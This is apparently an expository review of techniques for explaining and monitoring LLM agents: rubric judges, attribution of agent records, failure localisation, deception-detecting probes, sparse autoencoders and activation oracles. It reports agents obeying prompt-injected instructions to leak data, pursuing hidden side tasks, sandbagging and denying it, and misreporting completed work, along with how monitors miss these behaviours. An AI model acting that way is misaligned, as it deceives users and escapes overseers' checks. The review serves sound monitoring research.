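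The first benchmark, TAU-bench Airline, is the airline part of τ-bench. An agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 50 requests using the airline's booking tools and completed 28. On AssistantBench, an agent based on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 web research tasks and completed two.

Chaduvula and colleagues published proportions instead of counts, but the counts can be worked out. On the airline tasks, all their proportions fit 19 failed and 31 successful runs:

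| Rubric violated | Failed runs flagged (of 19) | Successful runs flagged (of 31) | Success rate with flag | Success rate without flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| State consistency | 10 | 6 | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Intent alignment | 12 | 13 | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| Plan adherence | 4 | 4 | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Error recovery | 13 | 21 | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Tool-choice accuracy | 5 | 9 | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| Tool correctness | 6 | 14 | 70.0% | 56.7% |

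State consistency best separated successful runs from failed ones. An agent violates it if, for example, it keeps using a travel date that the passenger has since changed. Of the 16 runs flagged for this violation, 6 succeeded (37.5%), compared with 25 of the 34 runs without the flag (73.5%). Runs with a tool-correctness flag succeeded more often than runs without one. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the tool-correctness rubric catches minor, recoverable mistakes, perhaps made while attempting more complex calls.

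These counts conflict with the paper's table of runs, which lists 22 failures and 28 successes. Three runs seem to have been counted as successes in one analysis and as failures in the other. If the table is right and nothing else changed, the success rate would be between 18.8% and 37.5% for runs with a state-consistency flag and between 64.7% and 73.5% for runs without one, depending on which three runs were reclassified. Flagged runs would still succeed less often than unflagged runs in every case.

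The evidence is also weaker than the 36-point gap suggests. If flags and outcomes were unrelated, a gap at least this unusual would occur about 3% of the time, based on an exact test on the inferred counts. With six rubrics, the chance of at least one such gap would be roughly 15%.

State consistency did not predict failure on AssistantBench. GPT-5 flagged it in 14 of the 31 failed runs and in one of the two successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues instead emphasise tool choice, which GPT-5 flagged in 15 failed runs and no successful ones, and call such errors "hard blockers". But with only two successful runs, this difference is weak evidence. If the 15 flags had been assigned to the 33 runs at random, there would have been a 29% chance that neither successful run was flagged. The results therefore can't show whether agents really fail differently on the two benchmarks.

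### Whether attribution can locate a failure

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution methods such as SHAP cannot reliably show where an agent run went wrong, whereas rubrics can. Their experiment does not test this directly, because they did not apply SHAP to the agent.

They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each rubric. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict success from these values, and used SHAP to explain the regression. Intent alignment had the largest average influence (0.473), followed by state consistency (0.422) and tool correctness (0.415). The other three rubrics each had an average influence of 0.122 or less.

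The six values contain no steps, so no attribution method could have found the faulty step from them. Two runs with the same flags get the same explanation, even if one agent went wrong at the start and the other at the end. GPT-5, by contrast, had the whole record. The experiment shows that SHAP can summarise which rubrics are associated with success, but the comparison with rubrics gave the two methods very different information.

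Showing that rubrics locate failures better also requires evidence that GPT-5's flags are correct. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that an automated judge introduces subjectivity, and they say human evaluation remains a challenge. Their figures relate the flags to success over many runs, but a flag could predict failure well without identifying the step that caused it.

### Scoring the parts of a record

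A fairer test applies attribution to the record itself. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, divide a record into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$, such as user messages, thoughts, tool calls, tool results and memories. They show these to the agent's language model one at a time and measure how likely it is to produce the action $a$ that the agent actually took. The score of component $i$ is the change when that component appears:

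$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1}).$$

In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund nobody requested. The numbers below are invented to show how the method would explain the refund.

| Component added | $\log p(a)$ afterwards | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent's instructions | −14 | – |
| Customer's question | −12 | +2 |
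| Memory that refunds earned high ratings | −4 | +8 |
| Tracking result | −3 | +1 |

The memory has by far the highest score, since it makes the refund about 3,000 times as likely ($e^8$). The customer was satisfied and the tool calls worked, so a search for errors might have found nothing.

To narrow the explanation, Qian and colleagues score each sentence in the most influential components. The score is the sum of two quantities on the same logarithmic scale. The first is how much less likely the action becomes without the sentence. The second compares the action's likelihood given only the sentence with its likelihood given the whole record up to that component.

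Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight records they constructed with one model, Llama-3.1-70B, and one agent framework. In one record, an agent instructed to encourage frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The method gave its highest score to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. In another record, an agent sent a private address to an outsider, and the method picked out the email containing the hidden instruction to do so.

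The top-ranked sentence matched the annotators' choice 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for removing each sentence in turn. A sentence counted as correct only if all five annotators had marked it. Qian and colleagues discuss examples for whole components but report no accuracy for them.

#### A larger benchmark

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, published in August 2026, provides the missing component-level measurement. It contains 1,351 records in the shared role-and-content format, each with one component labelled as the main cause of the agent's final behaviour. Each record ends with the agent completing the user's task, taking an unsafe action or refusing an unsafe request.

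The researchers tested two methods. Incremental attribution is the method of Qian and colleagues for components. Leave-one-out attribution keeps the full record $\tau$, removes one component $c_i$ and measures the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) in the likelihood of the behaviour $y$:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log p(y \mid \tau) - \log p(y \mid \tau \setminus c_i)\Big].$$

The methods can disagree when a record contains the same information twice. If the memory about refunds appears again in a later summary, incremental attribution gives most of the credit to its first appearance. Leave-one-out may give little credit to either, since removing one leaves the other in place.

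The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that always names the last component before the behaviour, calculated from the number of records in which that component is the labelled cause.

| Behaviour | Records tested | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Always the last component |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Completing the task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% | 28.6% |
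| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% | 35.6% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% | 50.1% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% | 37.9% |

Incremental attribution did slightly worse overall than the simple rule, and far worse on refusals. Leave-one-out beat the rule for all three behaviours, but much of its success came from nearby causes. For unsafe actions, it found 85.2% of causes immediately before the action and 36.8% of those further back. Someone investigating an attack may well need to find distant causes, since a malicious instruction can stay in an agent's memory for many steps before it has an effect.

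Task completion was the easiest behaviour to attribute with incremental attribution and the hardest with leave-one-out, although the paper states that it was easier than the other behaviours with both methods. Leave-one-out may have done worse because an agent's later messages and tool calls repeat what the user wanted, so removing the original request changes little. Among task-completion records with a distant cause, leave-one-out found 12.0% of the causes, while incremental attribution found 46.9%.

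Accuracy also varied between frameworks, even though all the records had the same format. Leave-one-out found the cause of 60.2% of unsafe actions in AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return, and 59.7% in Agent3Sigma Stage, which has longer conversations. In Agent3Sigma Canary, where agents use real tools and files, it found 32.5%. An engineer could therefore move the method to a new framework quickly and not notice that it had lost almost half its accuracy.

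For unsafe actions with several causes, the benchmark also labels chains of contributing components. Depending on the framework, the top three components ranked by leave-one-out included 63.5% to 89.7% of the steps that carried out an unsafe action, but only 21.4% to 29.2% of the steps through which an attacker had gained influence.

Language models helped produce and check the labels, and people reviewed them. The researchers acknowledge that some records allow other plausible explanations. The labelling procedure does not include rerunning the agent without the supposed cause to see whether its behaviour changes. A high score therefore shows that a method agrees with a careful reader, which is weaker evidence of fidelity than a change in behaviour would be.

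### Finding the step where a run failed

The Who&When dataset tests how well language models can locate a failure. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. People designed one of these systems, Magentic-One, and an algorithm generated the others.

They define a decisive error by imagining a correction. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and later steps adjusted to match. The step to find is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

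$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\}.$$

The three experts judged this by reading and discussing the logs, which took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial annotations.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. Where the table gives two figures, the first is with the correct answer to the original task provided to GPT-4o, and the second is without it.

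| Method | Correct agent (average) | Correct step, generated systems | Correct step, Magentic-One |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 12.5% / 13.5% | 5.3% / 3.5% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 25.5% / 15.3% | 7.0% / 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 24.0% / 16.6% | 6.9% / 6.9% |

The paper's headline result of 14.2% for finding the step is the average of the four step-by-step figures. Random guessing, averaged the same way, scores 11.6%. When the methods were not given the correct answer, they all did worse than random guessing on the generated systems.

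Long logs were especially difficult, and all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the exact step in Magentic-One records of 93 to 130 steps. But an engineer may not need the exact step. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, the method that read the whole log at once succeeded on 43.1% of Magentic-One records. Across all the Magentic-One records, the three methods also correctly identified which of the system's agents caused the most failures. They could therefore help a team decide which agent to improve first, even though they often misdiagnosed individual runs.

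#### Later results

Results have improved since then. Barke and colleagues annotated 170 failed runs from several sources, looking in each for the first failure that the agent did not recover from. This can differ from the step labelled in Who&When. In one Magentic-One run, Zhang and colleagues had marked an error, but the system recovered from it by switching to another agent. It failed only after it invented a file path.

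Barke and colleagues adapted the Who&When method to their definition and compared it with AgentRx. AgentRx raised accuracy at finding the exact step from 18.8% to 42.7% on retail tasks from τ-bench, from 64.3% to 82.5% on Flash, and from 32.6% to 61.5% on a mixed set of earlier records. The AgentRx figures are for whichever version did best on each set.

Much of the gain did not depend on the evidence that AgentRx collects. Given only the record and a description of failure types, GPT-5 reached 29.9%, 80.2% and 51.9% on the same three sets, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement on Flash.

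### General rubrics and rules written for the task

Chaduvula and colleagues did not compare their six rubrics with rules taken from the airline's own policy. The AgentRx experiments come closer, because they separate a general checklist from checks written for each task.

The checklist consists of yes-or-no questions about nine general types of failure, such as misreading a tool's output or inventing information. The task-specific checks are constraints that a language model writes from descriptions of the available tools, the task's policy if there is one, and the record so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the agent's step must pass. For example, when a shopping agent reports that 11 T-shirts are available, a constraint requires that number to match a count of the T-shirts in the tool's output. AgentRx checks some constraints with code and others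 with a language model, then gives the judge a list of violations with the evidence for each.

The table shows how often the judge found the exact step when AgentRx wrote constraints at every step:

| Records | Judge alone | General checklist | Task constraints | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| τ-bench retail (39) | 29.9% | 30.8% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Flash (42) | 80.2% | 82.5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
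| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 35.6% |
| Mixed earlier records (45) | 51.9% | 55.6% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

Task constraints helped most on τ-bench, the one set for which Barke and colleagues mention a policy document, while the general checklist barely helped there. This suggests that knowing the shop's rules matters, but constraints produced only four or five more correct answers than the checklist in 39 records. Constraints also helped on the mixed records, so some of the benefit may come from routinely checking the agent's statements against tool outputs, which requires no policy.

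Neither approach handled every kind of failure. A third of the τ-bench failures happened because the agent lacked information it needed from the user. The judge never assigned these to the right category, either with the checklist alone or with constraints added. A constraint check can also detect a real violation that is only a consequence of the original mistake. In one run, Magentic-One wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF, but the judge attributed the failure to a safety filter that stopped the system much later.

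The constraints also raise the running cost. Diagnosing a record cost about $0.05 with the judge alone and $0.18 when AgentRx wrote all its constraints in one pass. Writing them at every step costs more.

#### Hand-written rules on a support desk

Mohammadi compared language-model judges with rules hand-coded for one task. He copied correct runs of the simulated support desk and inserted one known fault into each copy, such as a refund without an eligibility check. He then mixed the 300 faulty runs, which covered six types of fault, with 100 correct ones.

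Eight coded rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, with no false alarms. The rules did not require a fixed order of tools, so they missed runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the refund policy. They also did not check the agent's final reply, so they missed invented promises. A tool-order rule written afterwards caught all 50 of the skipped-policy faults. But when a language model handled the requests, the same rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed, so a rule that works on scripted runs can be too strict for an agent that varies its approach.

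A 14-billion-parameter model told to check each step caught 85.7% of the faults with no false alarms, while the rules caught 66.7%. However, Mohammadi gave the judges the support desk's written procedure, so the experiment compares two ways of applying task-specific rules and does not test a general rubric.

The experiment also shows why the share of faults caught is a poor measure by itself. A smaller judge caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 correct runs. Mohammadi therefore compares how often a judge flags the faulty runs with how often it flags the correct runs they came from. The error-recovery rubric of Chaduvula and colleagues also fails to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, since GPT-5 flagged it in 68% of each group in the airline tasks.

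Faults that researchers insert may be easier to find than those that agents produce on their own. In a later run of the experiment, the 14-billion-parameter judge caught only 6 of the 13 language-model runs that the coded rules or an outcome check had flagged. In the seven it missed, the agent had stopped early but written a reply that made the case look settled.

### The agent's stated reasoning

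Many records also contain the agent's own account of what it is doing, such as "The customer is upset, so I will offer a refund." This is the easiest explanation to obtain in any environment, since the agent has already written it in the words of the task. But Chaduvula and colleagues warn that it may not reflect what caused the behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability, the extent to which observers can use such reasoning to check on a model.

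Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the action, tool result and state change that followed, and reporting any mismatch. This works well for statements of fact. When Magentic-One assumed it had a PDF, an engineer could check the tool's output and see that the download had failed. The same check would expose an agent that announced a $40 refund but issued $60.

Stated motives are harder to check. If the agent writes that it offered a refund because the customer was upset, the record can show that the customer was upset and that the agent issued a refund, but not that one led to the other. Attribution may not show this either, because the sentence "I will offer a refund" makes a refund very likely in the next step and so could score highly even if the agent had chosen the refund for another reason.

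Judges can give misleading accounts of their own work too. In one of Mohammadi's runs, the agent told a customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the record. The judge went through all six steps and concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, reporting 92% confidence. An engineer who read only that explanation would have believed that the judge had checked everything.

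An investigator could test an agent's stated motive by changing the relevant part of the record and running the agent again. Suppose an agent says it offered a refund because the customer was upset, but its memory also says that refunds earn high ratings. The investigator would keep the upset customer, delete that memory, and run the agent several times. If the agent usually stops offering refunds, its account left out something that mattered to the decision.

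## Explaining language-model agents from their internal activations

Rerunning an agent with part of its record deleted takes time, and it can only test causes that appear in the text. Researchers with access to the agent's language model can also examine its activations, the numbers the model computes between reading a text and writing the next token. The model has a series of layers, each of which produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. The list has the same length whether the agent is rebooking a flight or writing code, so the same software can read it in any environment. But the numbers are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

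### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from the activations. Suppose an engineer wants to catch false reports, such as an agent telling a customer that it has issued a refund when the refund tool returned an error. She collects true and false reports, runs the model on them and saves the activation $h$ at the last token of each. A linear probe computes the score

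$$s = w^\top h + b.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to reduce the average of $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, where $y$ is $+1$ for a false report and $-1$ for a true one. If the activation had three numbers instead of thousands, it might be $(2, -1, 0.5)$, with weights $(1.5, 0.5, -1)$ and constant $-0.5$. The score $s$ is then 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability that the report is false. This example adds 0.20 to the total loss if the report is false and 1.70 if it is true, in which case training will change the weights more.

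Engineers usually set a threshold that gives a tolerable rate of false alarms, then measure what share of false reports score above it. Researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

An accurate probe can still have poor fidelity, because the model may represent a fact without using it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that the ability to detect deception from activations and the ability to control it through them do not always occur together. To test fidelity, an engineer would have to change the activation along the direction $w$ and check whether the agent acts differently.

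### How a sparse autoencoder works

An engineer must decide what a probe should look for before training it. A sparse autoencoder needs no such decision. It is a network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few active features:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction learned in training, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $M$ is the total number of features. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, train the autoencoder to minimise

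$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is a sparsity penalty that adds up the strengths of the active features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) instead penalises the number of active features, $\|f(x)\|_0$.

The penalty can remove real information. Suppose an activation is exactly $4d_1 + d_2$, where the two directions are perpendicular. If the penalty counts features, using both gives a penalty of $2\lambda$ and no error, while using only $d_1$ gives a penalty of $\lambda$ and an error of 1. The autoencoder is trained to minimize the sum of penalty and error. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, using both features gives the lower total (1.0 against 1.5). When $\lambda$ is 2, omitting $d_2$ gives the lower total (3 against 4), even if $d_2$ is the feature an auditor needs.

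The features do not come with names, so O'Neill and colleagues had a language model read passages that activate each feature and write a description of it. They then tested whether a language model could use the description to identify which other passages activate the feature.

More than one set of features can describe the same activation, even when the features are well named. Paulo and Belrose, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, found that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned substantially different features if they started from different random values.

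### Broad and field-specific autoencoders

General autoencoders train on broad text and can miss concepts the language model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues cite an autoencoder whose 34 million features covered only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the language model could list them all.

They attribute such gaps to the limited number of features. Training reduces the average loss, so it favours features for patterns that are common in the training text. Suppose a feature for glandular fever reduces the loss by 4 whenever the disease is mentioned, and a feature for the word "often" reduces it by 0.1 whenever the word appears. If general text mentions the disease once in 100,000 tokens and "often" once in 100, the disease feature reduces the average loss per token by 0.00004 and the word feature by 0.001, which is 25 times as much. If medical text mentions the disease once in 2,000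 tokens, the disease feature reduces the average loss by 0.002 and becomes the more useful of the two.

O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 20 activations from two Gemma-2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and their answers (roughly 50 million tokens). They compared the results with GemmaScope, a set of general autoencoders for the same models. On medical text, the medical autoencoders explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations. The language models also predicted text better with the medical autoencoders' reconstructions in place of their activations than with GemmaScope's.

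The features also differed in subject. The medical examples include infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever), taste sensations and the femur, while the general examples include the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of "get". The descriptions in both lists are about equally good at predicting when their features activate, with an average F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but a high F1 score does not make a feature useful. For these hand-picked examples, the medical autoencoder's advantage is that its features are about medicine.

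Several details make the general conclusion less certain. About 94% of the questions came from one collection of entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the text into a uniform format, so some of the gain may come from learning the format rather than the medicine. They also used 49 million tokens each for training and the interpretability tests, all from this 50-million-token collection, so the two sets must have been nearly the same.

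In an earlier, better-controlled test, Muhamed and colleagues took a general autoencoder with 16,384 features and continued training it on 13.9 million tokens of web text that a search program had selected for its similarity to physics papers. For comparison, they continued training a second copy on unselected web text. The specialised version preserved the language model's predictions better on physics text and represented more of the rare physics words.

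Muhamed and colleagues also used specialised autoencoders to correct a classifier that had learned professions from biographies of male professors and female nurses. Removing gender-related features raised accuracy by 12.5% on the group with the lowest accuracy. This is evidence that the features affect the classifier's output. But they chose which features to remove by measuring their effects, so the result doesn't show that a person could have chosen the features from their names.

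All these results come from single texts, and O'Neill and colleagues report no test outside medicine. Performance would probably drop in other fields, because a feature for the femur doesn't help explain an airline booking. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on a model's pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while those trained on chat data did. A change of format within a field can also matter. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on a small sample of physics papers, results improved on similar papers but got worse on physics questions written as instructions.

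An engineer who wants to use a medical autoencoder on a hospital-booking agent should therefore measure its reconstruction error on the agent's own records, which also contain tool calls and error messages. If the error is high, training a new version may be practical, since Muhamed and colleagues' experiments each took under 12 hours on four graphics processors. The engineer would then need to name the new features.

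### Moving probes between tasks: single texts and conversations

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deception at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the experiment and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging deception. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

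Cooney and colleagues also trained models to hide something. One model treated its user as female, using feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but said it did not know the user's gender when asked. On lies like this, two earlier detectors, including the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, had median balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so random guessing would score about 0.50. A new probe applied to the model's answer to a follow-up question reached 0.65.

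A likely cause is that the training examples differed in more than honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests in which the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model is asked "What is 7+6?" and told to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the true answer as a lie. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests of this kind. A new probe, trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three.

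Training on more varied examples also helps probes detect different kinds of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked well on the others. However, a probe trained on lies told where the context called for a false answer scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five kinds, meaning it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones. A probe trained on all the kinds together performed well on every one.

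### Moving probes between tasks: agents acting over many steps

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether varied but simple examples are enough to monitor agents. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should be able to recognize as false. They took about three quarters of the transcripts from existing datasets and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and either a true or a false reply.

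The researchers then applied the probes to SHADE-Arena, where agents use tools to complete a user's task. In half of the runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a side task the user had not requested. After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and subtracted the probe's score for the reply "Yes" from its score for "No".

The table shows the share of steps flagged after the side task began. The MLP probe is a small neural network that reads one token. The axial and EFC probes combine information from many tokens and layers.

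| Agent's model | MLP, 1% false alarms | Axial, 1% false alarms | EFC, 1% false alarms | EFC, 5% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.9% | 7.2% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% | 93.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 39.2% | 29.9% | 29.1% | 72.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.5% | 61.2% | 64.5% | 89.2% |

These results are much better than the earlier probes' failures would suggest, but they vary widely between models. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the axial or EFC probe, but at the 1% threshold a set of linear probes did best on Nemotron-3 Ultra (45.6%) and worst on Kimi K3 (16.4%). An engineer would have to compare the probes on her own agent before choosing one.

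The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using honest steps from the same test. The agents had been told to pursue the side tasks, so the test does not cover agents that form harmful plans on their own. However, the test counts the steps before the side task began as honest, so a probe that only detected the hidden instruction would have raised false alarms on those steps.

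A false-alarm rate of 1% per step can add up to a high rate over a whole run. Runs by the three largest models averaged about 34 steps, and an honest run of that length would have a 29% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent. They probably cluster in particular runs, which would make the true figure lower. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that developers mostly use a probe that needs little compute to trigger a classifier that needs more, so that the probe's false alarms do less harm.

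The probes needed some adjustment for another set of tasks, BashArena. Runs there are long, and the general question produced too many false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues replaced it with "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", which raised AUROC by up to 0.12. They chose this question after comparing results on the test transcripts, but an engineer with a new environment may have no labelled runs to compare. Leaving the agent's earlier reasoning in the transcript lowered the probes' AUROC on Nemotron-3 Nano to between 0.47 and 0.60, close to guessing, but barely changed it on Nemotron-3 Ultra.

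### Moving probes and features between models

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes for each model and reused only their transcripts and training procedure. Reusing a trained probe is harder because another model may represent the same property with different numbers, or with more or fewer of them.

The easiest case for transfer is a later version of the same model. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a probe on a base model to predict whether the answer to a problem could be derived, then applied it unchanged to the model after further training. In ten runs where the model's behaviour had changed for the worse, the probe still mostly ranked the problems correctly (AUROC 0.92–0.99), but its scores had shifted. A positive score was supposed to mean that the answer could be derived, yet problems without a derivable answer averaged between +2 and +13, so keeping the old cutoff would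 have misclassified many of them. These tests used single prompts.

For two different models, researchers can learn a conversion between their activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant. Suppose $h_S \approx A h_L + c$, where $h_S$ comes from a small model and $h_L$ from a large one. A probe trained on the small model then becomes

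$$s = w^\top(A h_L + c) + b = (A^\top w)^\top h_L + (w^\top c + b),$$

which is an ordinary linear probe for the large model. Learning the map requires activations from both models on the same texts, but no new labels for the property.

Chen and colleagues found that the converted probes performed about as well as probes trained directly on the target model. They also converted autoencoders from small models to large ones, and starting from a converted autoencoder reduced training compute by up to 50%. Features for meaning transferred noticeably differently from features for text structure, so transferring one feature successfully doesn't guarantee that others will transfer. These results come from language-model text rather than agent runs.

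Engineers can also replay one model's transcripts through another model and apply a probe to the second model's activations. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had agents complete everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as conflicting orders. The runs averaged 16 turns, and an automated judge labelled misleading reports. The researchers replayed Gemini models' runs through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to its activations.

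The probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 7 of 37 misleading runs (18.9%) at a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Its training data included labels from the same benchmark as well as synthetic dialogues, so these results do not test transfer from simple examples.

This approach works even when a company does not release its model's activations, but the probe explains how GLM processed Gemini's transcript. GLM's activations could not reveal information in Gemini's internal state that never appeared in the text. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that autoencoder features from smaller models can predict the actions of larger ones. As with a surrogate, these predictions do not show why the larger model acted.

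### Models that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual design. Researchers record the activations of the model they want to study as it processes a text. They insert these activations at placeholder tokens in the input to a copy of that model, next to a question such as "Does the speaker believe this?", and train the copy to write the answer.

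An engineer can then ask about a new property without collecting labels or training a new probe. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on diverse tasks and found that they worked in settings unlike their training data. On tests of uncovering what a model was hiding, the oracles matched or outperformed other methods that use activations. These results do not come from long agent runs. The oracle is also a modified copy of the model it reads, so an engineer who switches to a different kind of model would normally have to train a new oracle.

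Activation oracles can also give fluent answers when they fail. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* studies cases where an oracle may not report particular concepts even though the activation contains information about them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also found that the internal signal for an oracle's stated confidence was almost unrelated to its signal for correctness. Another group reduced invented answers by asking the same question several times and keeping only the answers that agreed often enough.

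Hollinsworth and colleagues used an oracle to investigate why one of their probes failed. The model had been trained to do badly on maths questions and deny it, and the probe barely distinguished its false denials from honest ones (AUROC 0.63). The oracle's answers suggested that the model did not believe it had this goal when denying it, in which case the denial was not a lie. Because the oracle could also have been wrong, they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation. The probe's AUROC then rose to 0.93. This is stronger evidence than the oracle's answers because it came from changing what the model had just read.

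## What explanations do to users' understanding and trust

An explanation can be faithful to the agent and still be no help to the person who reads it. Suppose the hospital's nurses receive explanations of the robot's routes for a month. Researchers could then measure four outcomes:

- prediction: whether the nurses know which corridor the robot will take next
- fault-finding: whether they notice that it avoids polished floors
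- satisfaction: whether they like the explanations and find them complete
- calibrated trust: whether they rely on the robot as much as its performance deserves, and no more

Many studies measure trust only by asking people how much they trust an agent. In the "trust calibration task" of *ReShap*, participants watched pairs of game clips and rated their trust in each agent from 1 to 5. These ratings measure how much people trust an agent, but not whether it deserves that trust. People also differ in how readily they trust machines, so Winikoff included questions about trust in technology generally.

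*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) studies a program that classifies skin lesions. It compares each participant's judgements of the program with the program's measured performance on the 15 cases that participant saw. Participants earned a bonus for estimating the program's quality accurately, whether their trust was high or low. By this standard, a nurse who expects the robot to make 90% of its trips on time trusts it too much if the true figure is 70%. An explanation that lowered her expectation to 75% would improve her calibration, but an ordinary questionnaire would record a loss of trust.

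People also show trust by handing over control. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave an agent feedback and later chose whether to let it act for them. Average satisfaction was similar for three kinds of explanation (4.98, 4.90 and 4.61), but people who saw one of these, "salient contrast", delegated most often. They were also the only group in which the agents of those who delegated scored significantly better than the agents of those who didn't. Salient contrast explanations apparently helped people judge when to delegate, a benefit that the satisfaction scores did not show.

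Ratings of satisfaction and trust often rise together. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a strong correlation between them for all three of its explanation designs. This may be because good explanations earn trust, but it may also be because people in a good mood rate everything highly, so high ratings on both scales are weaker evidence of a good explanation than they seem.

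### Two early studies with strategy games

Madumal and colleagues tested their action influence model with 120 people recruited online. The model uses a hand-drawn causal graph to link an action to the agent's goals. They split the participants equally into four groups. The first received no explanations, the second received a template naming a variable that the action would probably increase, the third received causal explanations, and the fourth received a more detailed version with extra low-level actions in the graph.

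Participants watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent, and those in the explanation groups could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
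|---|---:|
| None | 8.53 |
| Template naming a relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |

People without explanations scored little more than someone who always answered "I don't know". The causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and the template (p = 0.034), but the detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation. When Madumal and colleagues removed the credit for "I don't know", the scores corresponded to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 without any explanation.

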